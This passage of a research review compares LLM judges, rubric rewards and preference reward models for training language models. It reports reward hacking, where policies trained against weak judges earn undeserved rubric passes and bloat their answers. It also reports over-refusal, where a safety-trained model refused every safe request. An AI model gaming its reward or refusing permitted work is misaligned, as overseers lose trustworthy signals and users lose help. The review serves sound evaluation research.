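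In an extreme case, a judge could get all ten verdicts wrong for one answer in ten and none wrong for the others. Its error rate would still be 10 per cent. It would judge 90 per cent of answers perfectly, compared with 35 per cent if errors were independent, but its scores for the remaining answers would be worthless. Item response scoring has this problem too. It assumes that verdicts are independent once the answer's quality is known, so it would count one mistaken impression, repeated over ten criteria, as ten pieces of evidence.

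Asking the same judge again removes only some of its errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* reports that a majority vote over repeated judgements improved accuracy, but that most of the gain came within three to five votes. Beyond that, the judge mostly repeats the same mistakes.

### How often judges get a verdict right

The same paper presents RuVerBench, a benchmark that tests verdicts directly. It contains 2,458 cases, each with one criterion, one output and a human label. The outputs are research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and records of coding assistants at work, which average 49,400. Two groups of people labelled every case separately and agreed on 90.4 per cent of them. The researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

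The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones, so a judge that marks every criterion as met scores 50%.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6 | 61.7 |
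| People | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best models are about as accurate as people here, even though the comparison favours people because their own labels were used to produce the final labels. An error rate of 10 per cent is therefore realistic for long coding records, even with a very good judge.

One example in the paper, condensed from a real case, shows how a sensible judge goes wrong. A hidden instruction told a coding assistant never to reveal secret keys and never to mention the rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused, explaining that the workspace had a strict rule against exposing secrets. The criterion was that the assistant should not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The judge passed the response because the assistant had kept the key secret, which was more important but was not what the criterion covered.

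The researchers found two main kinds of error among frontier models. A judge may accept partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion, or add requirements that the criterion doesn't contain. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1 per cent on reports and 20.6 per cent on coding. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records and permissive on reports, so a judge's leniency can depend on the task.

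Prompting helped some judges and made others worse. Telling judges to count a criterion as met only if the output satisfied it explicitly and completely raised Qwen3.5-27B's coding score by 11.8 points but lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, a stronger model, by 9.2. Asking for verdicts on four or five criteria in one call lowered the coding score of every model in that test, often by ten points or more. On research reports, the changes were small and mixed.

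Other tests give less reassuring figures. Sharma and colleagues had nine experts and three language models judge reports from commercial research tools. They measured agreement by macro F1, which averages a judge's F1 score over the possible verdicts so that a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. When judges could choose only "met" or "not met", agreement ranged from 0.72 to 0.76. When they could also choose "partly met", it fell to between 0.53 and 0.57. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity, though some of the drop is to be expected when judges have more options.

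RuVerBench takes some of its criteria from ResearchRubrics, but several things could explain why their results differ. The two use different measures, and the judges in RuVerBench are newer. Its researchers also removed about 6 per cent of the criteria they collected because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify, and rechecked every disputed label. Its scores are a fair estimate for clear criteria with a definite answer, but judges will probably score lower on a rubric written in an afternoon.

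For small models, accuracy also depends on how researchers extract the verdict. Xie and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B on science questions, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. Its macro F1 was 0.443 when it wrote out its verdict and 0.449 when they compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.835. The activations evidently contain much of the information needed to match GPT-4o's verdicts, but the model's outputs don't reflect it.

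More accurate verdicts didn't always train a better model. The same kind of classifier built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 was more accurate, at 0.864, but a model trained on its scores reached only 0.506 on the final rubric evaluation, compared with 0.643 for a model trained on the smaller judge's scores. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger judge's scores bunched near the limit of the scale, so good and bad answers received similar scores during training.

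### How the wording of criteria affects agreement

Sharma and colleagues also tested two changes to the wording of their criteria. Adding short examples in brackets, such as the name of a relevant policy, raised agreement with the experts by 3 to 4 per cent according to the paper's text, and by 1.2 to 2.8 points in its detailed results for met-or-not verdicts. Having a language model rewrite and expand the criteria lowered agreement by 15 to 20 per cent according to the text, and by 19 to 22 points in the detailed results.

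The loss is large by either figure. The rewritten criteria also contained examples, so examples alone don't guarantee an improvement. Sharma and colleagues think the rewriting changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. If the experts had judged the reports by the original wording, a judge could apply an altered criterion perfectly and still disagree with them.

A more careful kind of rewriting avoided this damage but did not bring the judges' verdicts closer to people's. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, split each rubric into clauses, found the ones on which a panel of five models from three companies disagreed most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify them. As a control, Opus also edited the same number of other clauses in the same way. No human labels influenced the edits.

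On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with expert ratings, clarifying the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646. These figures are Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Editing the control clauses instead left agreement at 0.572, so the gain depended on which clauses were edited. But the correlation between the judges' average rating and the experts' changed by only −0.007, well within the margin of error.

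On two other collections, HealthBench and a set of chat dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance. In all three collections, agreement with people was slightly lower after clarifying the disputed clauses than after editing the control clauses, though the differences could be due to chance.

Han and Kim explain convincingly that when a clause has two readings, the editor must pick one, and without human labels it can't know which one the human raters had in mind. The judges then agree on a reading that may be wrong. Their agreement is therefore not a reliable measure of accuracy, though it is tempting to use it as one because it is easy to measure. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses and a small number of human labels to decide what those clauses should mean.

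A preliminary check in the same study found a simpler problem with wording. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer does not ask the user for more information. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged an answer made up entirely of questions, it correctly explained that the answer should fail, but returned "true" for whether the criterion was met. Some scoring methods create more of these negative criteria by rewriting faults as things to avoid.

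### Using several judges

Different judges can give the same outputs quite different scores. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash check research reports against 931 expert-written criteria. The two agreed on 78.5 per cent of verdicts, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.53. OpenAI's research tool averaged 0.620 with one judge and 0.771 with the other. Both judges ranked Google's tool above it, but the difference was statistically significant only with Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts.

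These differences also affect training. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with five judges and the same rubrics. Each judge read the rubric and gave one overall rating. On the English part of HealthBench, the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training, so the best judge produced about twice the gain of the worst.

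Averaging two judges didn't help. One pair produced a model that scored 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 scored by the models each judge produced alone. Liu and colleagues therefore added two steps. The first gives more weight to a confident judge. It uses the probabilities a judge assigns to the ratings from 1 to 5 to calculate an average and a variance, then weights the average by 1/(1 + variance). Suppose one judge is certain of a 4, which gives a variance of 0 and a weight of 1, and another is split evenly between 1 and 5, which gives an average of 3, a variance of 4 and a weight of 0.2. The combined rating is (4 + 0.6)/1.2 ≈ 3.8, compared with 3.5 for a plain average.

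The second step gives the group's average reward to any answer on which the judges differ by more than a set amount, about 1.2 points on the five-point scale for the medical questions, so training neither encourages nor discourages that answer. With both steps, a model trained using a pair of judges scored 0.364, compared with 0.339 for one trained using the best single judge.

The evidence for the remedy is weaker than that result suggests. In a test on 1,000 of the HealthBench prompts, using the other pair of judges, the score was 0.314 when training ignored no answers, 0.273 when it ignored 2 per cent and 0.330 when it ignored 5 per cent. The score fell and then rose, which looks more like chance variation between training runs than an effect of the filter. The researchers also chose the 5 per cent setting because it did best on those prompts, which come from the same test as the main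 result. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the pair scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406 across five training runs per method, which is not a significant difference.

Panels can also do worse than their best member. Rao and Callison-Burch compared judges with reference labels on 80 chatbot conversations. A majority vote among three models was right 57.1 per cent of the time, while one of the three, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 60.4 per cent of the time on its own. Another was right only 19.4 per cent of the time, so the panel was not a strong one. Frontier models' errors overlapped little on RuVerBench, which suggests that voting can help more when the judges are good, because a majority of three is wrong only when at least two of them make the same mistake.

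Liu and colleagues acknowledge another drawback of ignoring disputed answers. If one judge notices that an answer allows six tablets a day and the other doesn't, their ratings may be far apart. The filter then discards the warning, so training does nothing to discourage the answer.

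## Rubric rewards compared with holistic preference labels

A score built from verdicts on rubric criteria can replace a reward model trained on preference labels. To find out which trains a better policy, researchers have to change only the reward. Few have done this, and in several studies the rubric condition also used a stronger model or the correct answer.

### What each kind of label teaches

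Reward models usually learn from preference labels through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, it assumes that

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training reduces −log P for the choices that labelers made, which pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the rejected one's.

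Only the difference between two answers' scores counts, so scores of 3 and 1 fit the labels exactly as well as 103 and 101. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality for this reason. A rubric score of 5/7, by contrast, means the answer earned five of seven points.

Rubric verdicts record more than a preference label does, but most of the extra detail never reaches the policy, because both are usually reduced to a single number or choice before training. The main thing a rubric adds is an explicit decision, before any answers are judged, about what counts. A reward model trained on preference labels has to infer this from many comparisons. If accurate answers in its training data also tend to be long, the comparisons may not be enough to determine which quality the labelers wanted.

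### What labels cost and where they go wrong

In the experiment with lawyers described earlier, Yang and colleagues found that comparing two answers took about 40 per cent of the time that rubric scoring did, though they warn that people may have been faster partly because they relied on rules of thumb. Someone also has to write the rubric. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians spent an average of 17.7 minutes on each accepted rubric, which comes to $29.50 at $100 an hour. The language model o3 wrote rubrics for about two cents each.

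Expert preference labels can be cheap but noisy. For *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians chose the better answer in each of 7,034 medical pairs, and physicians then checked rubrics that GPT-5.1 had drafted from those choices. The work took 632 hours at $24 an hour, or a little over $2 a pair. All three physicians agreed on 55.2 per cent of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so on average one physician's label would differ from the majority on about 15 per cent of pairs.

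A rubric written for one prompt can score any number of answers to that prompt, but not answers to other prompts. Each new prompt therefore needs its own rubric, which means more work for people unless a model writes it. A trained reward model can score answers to prompts that nobody labelled, without a separate call for each criterion.

Both kinds of label can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes annotators at OpenAI who ranked replies to people talking about self-harm. Some favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help someone in another country. Correcting such mistakes often means collecting labels again. With a rubric, a developer can change one line, but a bad line affects every answer until somebody notices it.

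### Adding rules to preferences

The earliest direct comparison, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), used both kinds of label to train Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web. In one task, human raters chose the best of several replies. In the other, they received a single rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice", tried to make the chatbot break it, and reported whether it had.

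The researchers trained a preference reward model on the choices and a rule reward model on the reports. The rule model estimates the probability that a conversation breaks a given rule. During reinforcement learning, they put the preference score and the average rule score on a common scale and added them.

With the preference score alone, people liked the chatbot's replies much more than the original model's, but the chatbot also broke rules more often. One likely reason is that many of the people who chose replies had never worked on the rules and may have picked rule-breaking replies without knowing it. Adding the rule score reduced violations, as did adding hostile conversations to the training data. Making both changes gave the lowest violation rate in the comparison, and people still clearly preferred the chatbot's replies to the original model's. The finished Sparrow, which also chose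 the best of eight candidate replies, broke the targeted rule in 8 per cent of hostile conversations.

Glaese and colleagues illustrate the danger of rewarding harmlessness alone with an agent that always replies "I can't answer that", which never breaks a rule but is no help to users. A stronger AI judge can't explain Sparrow's improvement, because people supplied both kinds of label. The violation rate was always likely to improve because it counts breaches of the same rules the chatbot was trained on, so the preference rate is the more independent test.

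Mu and colleagues replaced the human reports with a language model's verdicts. They began with a reward model trained on preferences about helpfulness, then added a score for rules about unsafe requests:

total reward = preference score + Σ wᵢφᵢ

Here φᵢ is usually the grader's estimate of the probability that a statement about the answer is true, such as "contains judgmental language", and wᵢ is its weight. The researchers fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked synthetic answers in the order the policy on unsafe content required. As a baseline, they trained another model with extra human ratings of answers to the same prompts. Researchers judged the finished models' answers without knowing which model produced them.

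| Training signal | Avoids unsafe content (%) | Answers safe requests (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness preferences only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| With graded rules | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

F1 here treats the two percentages as equally important. The model trained with rules scored 5.4 points higher on it than the model trained on human ratings. But the model trained on human ratings was the safest, so a developer who cares far more about unsafe answers than about needless refusals might choose it. The rules' lead over helpfulness preferences alone is 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so it could be due to chance. The rules made a clearer difference on 790 unsafe requests from real users, where an OpenAI moderation model passed 73.7 per cent of answers after helpfulness training, 95.9 per cent with rules and 99.0 per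 cent with human ratings.

The first model trained on human ratings refused every safe request in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues found that only a third of the data for safe requests included a refusal with a low rating, so the reward model had learned that refusals were good. They added more examples of bad refusals by hand and trained again. The refusals that remained after retraining may come from the same imbalance, in which case better data collection would narrow the gap. Rules avoid the problem because the grader penalises a needless refusal whenever the policy produces one.

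The grader was about as large as the policy and the reward model, so the rules didn't depend on a bigger model. The method did also use nearly 27,000 synthetic answers. Mu and colleagues labelled only 518 answers themselves, which they used to tune the grader's prompts. When they cut the human safety data to 518 answers too, a medium-sized model trained on that smaller set was slightly less safe and refused slightly more safe requests than one trained with rules. They call this a ballpark comparison because different people labelled the two sets.

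The human evaluators knew the content policy well, so the test measured rule-following more than user preferences. The preference reward model was still useful. Without its score on safety prompts, the trained model refused slightly more safe requests.

### Replacing the reward model

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, scored answers against checklists instead of using a preference reward model. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write two answers to each request in a large collection from real users. A model ten times its size, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read sample answers of varying quality and listed the ways they could fail as weighted yes-or-no checks. It then scored both answers on each check from 0 to 100, averaging 25 attempts. When a program could make the check, such as counting commas, they included its result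 in the average.

The answer with the higher weighted score became the "chosen" one for direct preference optimisation. In other runs, a reward model or the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist picked the chosen answer.

| Source of the choices | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model (27B) | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
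| ArmoRM reward model (8B) | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| 72B judge, no checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| 72B judge, checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Checklists improved the policy on all five tests, including IFEval, where both reward models made it slightly worse. But FollowBench, InFoBench and IFEval all measure whether an answer meets the requirements in a request, which is what a checklist rewards. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare whole answers with another model's, and the Skywork reward model produced the best policy on both. The paper's claim that checklists are better than reward models therefore seems true only for tests that resemble checklists.

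In the comparison with reward models, the checklist method also uses a much larger judge. The judge without a checklist is a fairer baseline, and adding the checklist raised the trained policy's FollowBench score by 5 points. Part of that gain came from the programs, since the score fell to 73.8 without them. More computation may also have contributed. Sampling 25 scores for every check took 92 hours on eight high-end processors, while training took about three hours. With fewer samples, the gains on FollowBench were less consistent.

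In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy with the same data and settings, but with different rewards. Their judge identifies how two answers differ, writes weighted criteria about those differences, and compares the answers on each criterion. The policy trained with this judge averaged 71.3 on five tests, compared with 68.4 for a policy trained with a conventional reward model. A version that scored each answer separately against criteria averaged 69.4, so comparing answers directly accounted for more of the gain than using criteria did.

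The judge had 235 billion parameters, and its size may explain some of the improvement. Most of the gain came from one test of judging ability, JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. The average gain on the other four tests was about one point.

Jia and colleagues compared a rubric judge with a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs, both built on Qwen3-8B, but did not use either to train a policy. Averaged over four benchmarks, the rubric judge was 82.6 per cent accurate and the reward model 77.6 per cent. The rubric judge scored 9.8 points higher on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to small differences in content, and 16.1 points higher on JudgeBench, which tests judgements of complex reasoning. It scored about three points lower on each of the other two, one of which measures how well a judge predicts people's preferences.

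The rubric judge used more computation than a reward model of the same size. It wrote out its comparison and repeated it with the answers in the opposite order, while a reward model only returns a score. The rubric system also used some preference labels, since the researchers had refined its general instructions for writing criteria by testing them on about 2,000 human-labelled pairs.

### Rubrics compared with overall ratings

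*Rubrics as Rewards* tested rubrics on questions in medicine and science, about 20,000 in each field. The researchers, mostly at Scale AI, had GPT-4o write the medical rubrics and o3-mini the science ones. They gave the models a reference answer to each question. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, each labelled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis. The formula in the reference answer gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but the answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. One essential criterion is that an answer recommends about 150. A judge with this rubric doesn't need to know the right dose, because the criterion contains it.

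The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, generated 16 answers to each question. GPT-4o-mini scored them, and GRPO made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The researchers compared five ways of scoring.

| Method | What the judge sees besides the question and answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Likert | Nothing | One rating from 1 to 10 |
| Reference-Likert | The reference answer | One rating from 1 to 10 |
| RaR-Predefined | Four general criteria | Share of criteria met |
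| RaR-Explicit | The question's own rubric | Weighted share of criteria met |
| RaR-Implicit | The question's own rubric | One rating from 1 to 10 |

The study compares rubrics with a language model's overall ratings, not with a reward model trained on human preferences, so it can't show whether rubrics beat preference labels. RaR-Implicit did best overall, which complicates the case for judging each criterion separately. The four general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question.

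Compared with Direct-Likert, the best rubric method improved scores by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, the test with physician-written criteria, and by 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond. These are relative gains, so a 7 per cent improvement on a score of 35 would be about 2.5 points. The advantage over Reference-Likert was small.

GPQA-Diamond is the more informative test despite the smaller gain. Its science questions are multiple choice, so a policy can't raise its score by covering more points that a checklist might mention. HealthBench scores answers against criteria, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. The baselines had the same judge, but only the rubric methods trained the policy to meet checklist criteria as scored by that judge.

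A smaller experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Reward | No reference answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9 | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric | 32.0 | 35.9 |

The rubric added 8.1 points when neither method had a reference answer and 4.2 when both did. The 12-point gap between the lowest and highest scores overstates the rubric's effect because it also includes the effect of the reference answer. The paper claims that even its weakest rubric method significantly surpassed Reference-Likert, but the two scores are 32.0 and 31.7. Two of the paper's experiments appear to use the same rubric set-up, which scores 35.9 in one and 37.2 in the other, so a difference of 0.3 means very little.

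The rubrics in this table came from o3-mini, so the policy may have benefited from o3-mini's knowledge as well as from the checklist format. In another set of runs, GPT-4o-mini, which was also the judge, wrote the rubrics without reference answers. The policy scored 32.7, about 9 points higher than the policy trained on the same model's overall ratings, although these runs used about 4,000 training prompts instead of 3,500. This is probably the paper's best evidence that writing criteria first helps a judge. But HealthBench also grades answers against criteria, so the result doesn't show that the answers were better in ways that criteria don't measure.

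Training on physicians' own criteria produced a policy that scored 34.8, slightly below the 35.9 from rubrics that a model wrote using reference answers. The large gap between human-written and model-written rubrics on RubricBench didn't appear in this training experiment. The two results are compatible because RubricBench uses pairs chosen to mislead a judge, and the model writing rubrics here had a good answer to work from.

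### Whether small judges gain most

The same paper tests judges of different sizes on pairs of answers. The researchers took 3,027 answers that clinicians had approved and had o3 make a worse version of each, for example by removing a safety warning. They checked the worse versions by hand. Judges then rated both answers from 1 to 10, with or without a rubric. With a rubric, judges of every size more often rated the approved answer higher, and the smallest judges improved most.

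This test favours rubrics written from reference answers. The reference was probably the approved answer, in which case the rubric described the answer the judge was supposed to prefer. Rubrics written without reference answers helped less, but judges still did better with them than with no rubric, and this is more convincing evidence that rubrics help.

The researchers also trained policies with four of the judges on medical questions. The table gives the policies' scores in per cent.

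| Judge | With rubric | Without rubric | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 25.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 26.2 | 25.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 25.0 | 24.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 26.7 | 22.0 | 4.7 |

The smallest judge also gained the most here, but the next smallest gained almost nothing. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so the pattern depends heavily on one result for the 7-billion-parameter judge.

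In a later check, *QUBRIC* (2026) kept the rubrics fixed and varied the judge that supplied the reward. The policy trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge was about as good as those trained with a 235-billion-parameter judge or a proprietary Claude Sonnet model. The Sonnet judge also tended to reward longer answers. The result is consistent with the idea that rubrics make a judge's size less important, but doesn't test it, because all the judges had rubrics.

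### What only a holistic label can register

People can prefer an answer for a reason that nobody thought to write down. For example, Sparrow's developers asked raters to make the chatbot say anything harmful, without targeting a specific rule. At least 19 of 566 such conversations, only about 3 per cent, produced kinds of harm that no specific rule covered. A reward based on the specific rules alone would not penalise those harms.

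Two raters agreed less about whether a conversation was harmful in general (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37) than about whether it broke any of the specific rules (0.53). Glaese and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect whether a conversation broke any rule. A classifier given the separate rules scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and 0.81 with half the data. One trained only on whether any rule had been broken scored 0.77. The training of the two classifiers also differed in other ways. The test used the rules' own definition of harm, and its results are not evidence about the 19 conversations.

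Qualities missing from the rubric matter more in work such as essays. Mu and colleagues doubt that rules alone would be enough there, because explicit rules for a good essay are hard to write. They suggest using rules for definite requirements, such as avoiding slang, and preference labels for qualities that are harder to specify, such as coherence. The lawyers' greater success with paired comparisons also suggests that preference labels are useful for such qualities.

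Holistic labels also reflect unwanted influences. On AlpacaEval, the policy trained with the Skywork reward model beat the checklist policy by 8.6 points, but by only 4.4 after a correction for answer length. About half of the lead therefore seems to reflect longer answers, which people may or may not want. On Arena-Hard, however, a similar correction for style increased the Skywork policy's lead from 0.5 to 1.9 points, so the reward model had apparently learned something useful that the checklists missed.

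### The missing comparison at equal cost

A fair test would give two teams the same number of expert hours, one to write and apply criteria and the other to compare answers. Each team would train the same policy, and people who had seen neither the rubrics nor the labels would judge the results. No such test from 2026 seems to have been published. As a first step, Yang and colleagues suggest fitting a reward model to each kind of label and testing both on new tasks. By their timings, scoring 100 items with rubrics takes as long as making about 250 comparisons, so a rubric score would have to give a model two and a half times as much information as a comparison to be equally useful per hour.

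C2, the judge that learns when to distrust a rubric, comes closest to a like-for-like comparison, because Kawabata and Sugawara trained it and a rubric-free judge on the same kind of preference labels. But adding helpful and misleading rubrics gave C2's verifier more than 14,000 training examples, while the rubric-free judge had 5,000. The researchers equalised computation only when the judges were in use, not during training. They also measured how accurately the judges chose between answers, without testing how good a policy each would train.

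Rubrics that cost two cents each rely on a model's judgement instead of a person's, so they should be compared with preferences from the same model, which also cost almost nothing. The 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist provided this kind of comparison, and the checklist did better on all five tests.

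## What happens when a model is trained hard against a rubric

A judge that makes occasional mistakes can still rank answers well if the answers weren't written to exploit those mistakes. Reinforcement learning breaks this condition because it makes whatever scores highly more common, including answers that score highly only because the judge was wrong. A model is reward hacking when its training score rises while the quality the score should measure stays flat or falls.

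A policy trained against a rubric can score well with a bad answer in two ways. The first is a judging failure. Suppose a criterion for the medicine leaflet is "gives the limit as four tablets in 24 hours", and the judge passes an answer that only says to stay within the daily limit. The policy can then earn the points without ever giving the number. The second is an omission in the rubric, which a better judge won't fix. Suppose the judge gets every verdict right, but the policy adds that a double dose is fine on a bad day. No criterion forbids this, so the answer gets full marks.

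### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate the two failures. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of model-written rubrics. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and one with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, keeping the other settings the same.

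A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the policy's answers against the same rubrics but was not used in training. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 per cent of medical verdicts and 75.8 per cent of science ones. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1 per cent in both subjects.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge now passed but had failed at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new passes, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

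exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the pass is new, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the policy newly passes three criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the whole panel rejects only the pass with weight 3, the rate is 3/6, or 50 per cent.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical prompts and from 63 to 75 per cent on science. By the end, the panel found that most of the criteria the policy was newly credited with satisfying had not been met. The rate rose in the same way on medical prompts for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent on medical prompts and between 19 and 28 per cent on science, with no upward trend.

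The figures for GPT-OSS-120B are harder to interpret because it may sometimes be right when it disagrees with the panel. On a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had graded, it matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. GPT-4o-mini matched the experts less well, so the climb under this weak judge is better evidence of hacking.

HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, provides an outside check. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The paper describes this as losing 25 per cent of the gain, though its figures give 19 per cent. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The second half of training with the weak judge didn't help, but the policy still scored higher on this test at the end than at the start.

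Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 undeserved passes and sorted the explanations into three groups. In 36 per cent, the criterion had several parts and the judge passed an answer that met only some of them. In 35 per cent, the judge credited something the answer had only implied. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the exact claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same.

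### Knowing when to stop

The training judge's score gives no warning of this decline, because it keeps rising. The panel does give one, but it costs three calls to frontier models for every answer it checks. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore devised a measure that needs no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers compare how probable it finds those answers with and without the rubric:

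gap = average of [log p(answer | prompt) − log p(answer | prompt, rubric)]

The average is per token. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to answer as it would if shown the rubric. Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of the score's own peak. A developer could stop training when the gap peaks. But the measure uses answers written to satisfy the rubric as the ideal, so it can't be used to detect anything the rubric leaves out.

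### When the rubric score rises and the answers get worse

To look for omissions, the researchers compared answers to 500 prompts from the medical policy trained with the strong judge and from the starting model. The three panel models judged each pair with the rubric and, separately, without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent when they didn't.

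The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table gives the averages.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

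Training improved only completeness, which is mostly what the rubrics rewarded. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and the share of them that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent during training. Criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 per cent of the weight, and the share met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

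Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, print a RubricHub rubric that shows how this happens. The prompt asks for the typical age range of children who get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in toddlers. One sentence would answer it. Some of the rubric's 16 criteria require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two technical names for the injury, each used at least twice. One criterion requires a brief, direct statement of the age range, but most of the others reward writing more.

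### Whether the judges without a rubric could be wrong

The prompt for the rubric-free judges put long answers at a disadvantage. It instructed them to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. It also based the factual correctness score on the number of errors, with one or two false claims earning a 5 and five or more earning a 1. A long answer will do worse on that scale even if each of its claims is as reliable as a short answer's.

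In the results, answers to a prompt contained more false claims as they met more of the criteria that reward content, but the proportion of claims that were false barely changed. The correctness score may therefore be lower because the answers are longer, not because the model is less reliable. Whether the extra false claims make an answer worse depends on the reader. Someone looking up a dose may be worse off with four false statements among forty than with two among twenty.

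Length doesn't seem to explain all of the fall in ratings, though. In the medical run with the strong judge, answers grew 2.8-fold and GPT-5.4's overall rating fell by 0.95 points. In the science run with the weak judge, answers grew only 2.4-fold, but the rating fell by 1.65 points. If the judges were only penalising length, the rating should probably have fallen further in the medical run. The runs used different prompts, so this is suggestive at best.

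The result is also much weaker on HealthBench. Excluding ties, the rubric-free judges preferred the starting model on 57 per cent of HealthBench prompts, compared with 82 per cent of the original medical prompts. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and the score on the physicians' criteria went up.

Human experts checked the panel's verdicts on individual criteria, but nobody checked its preferences between whole answers. The rubric-free judges are probably right that the answers became bloated, because their length nearly tripled, which is easy to verify. It is much less certain that doctors or patients would prefer the starting model nearly four times out of five. A blind comparison by physicians would settle that question.

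### Planting a bias to see how hacking begins

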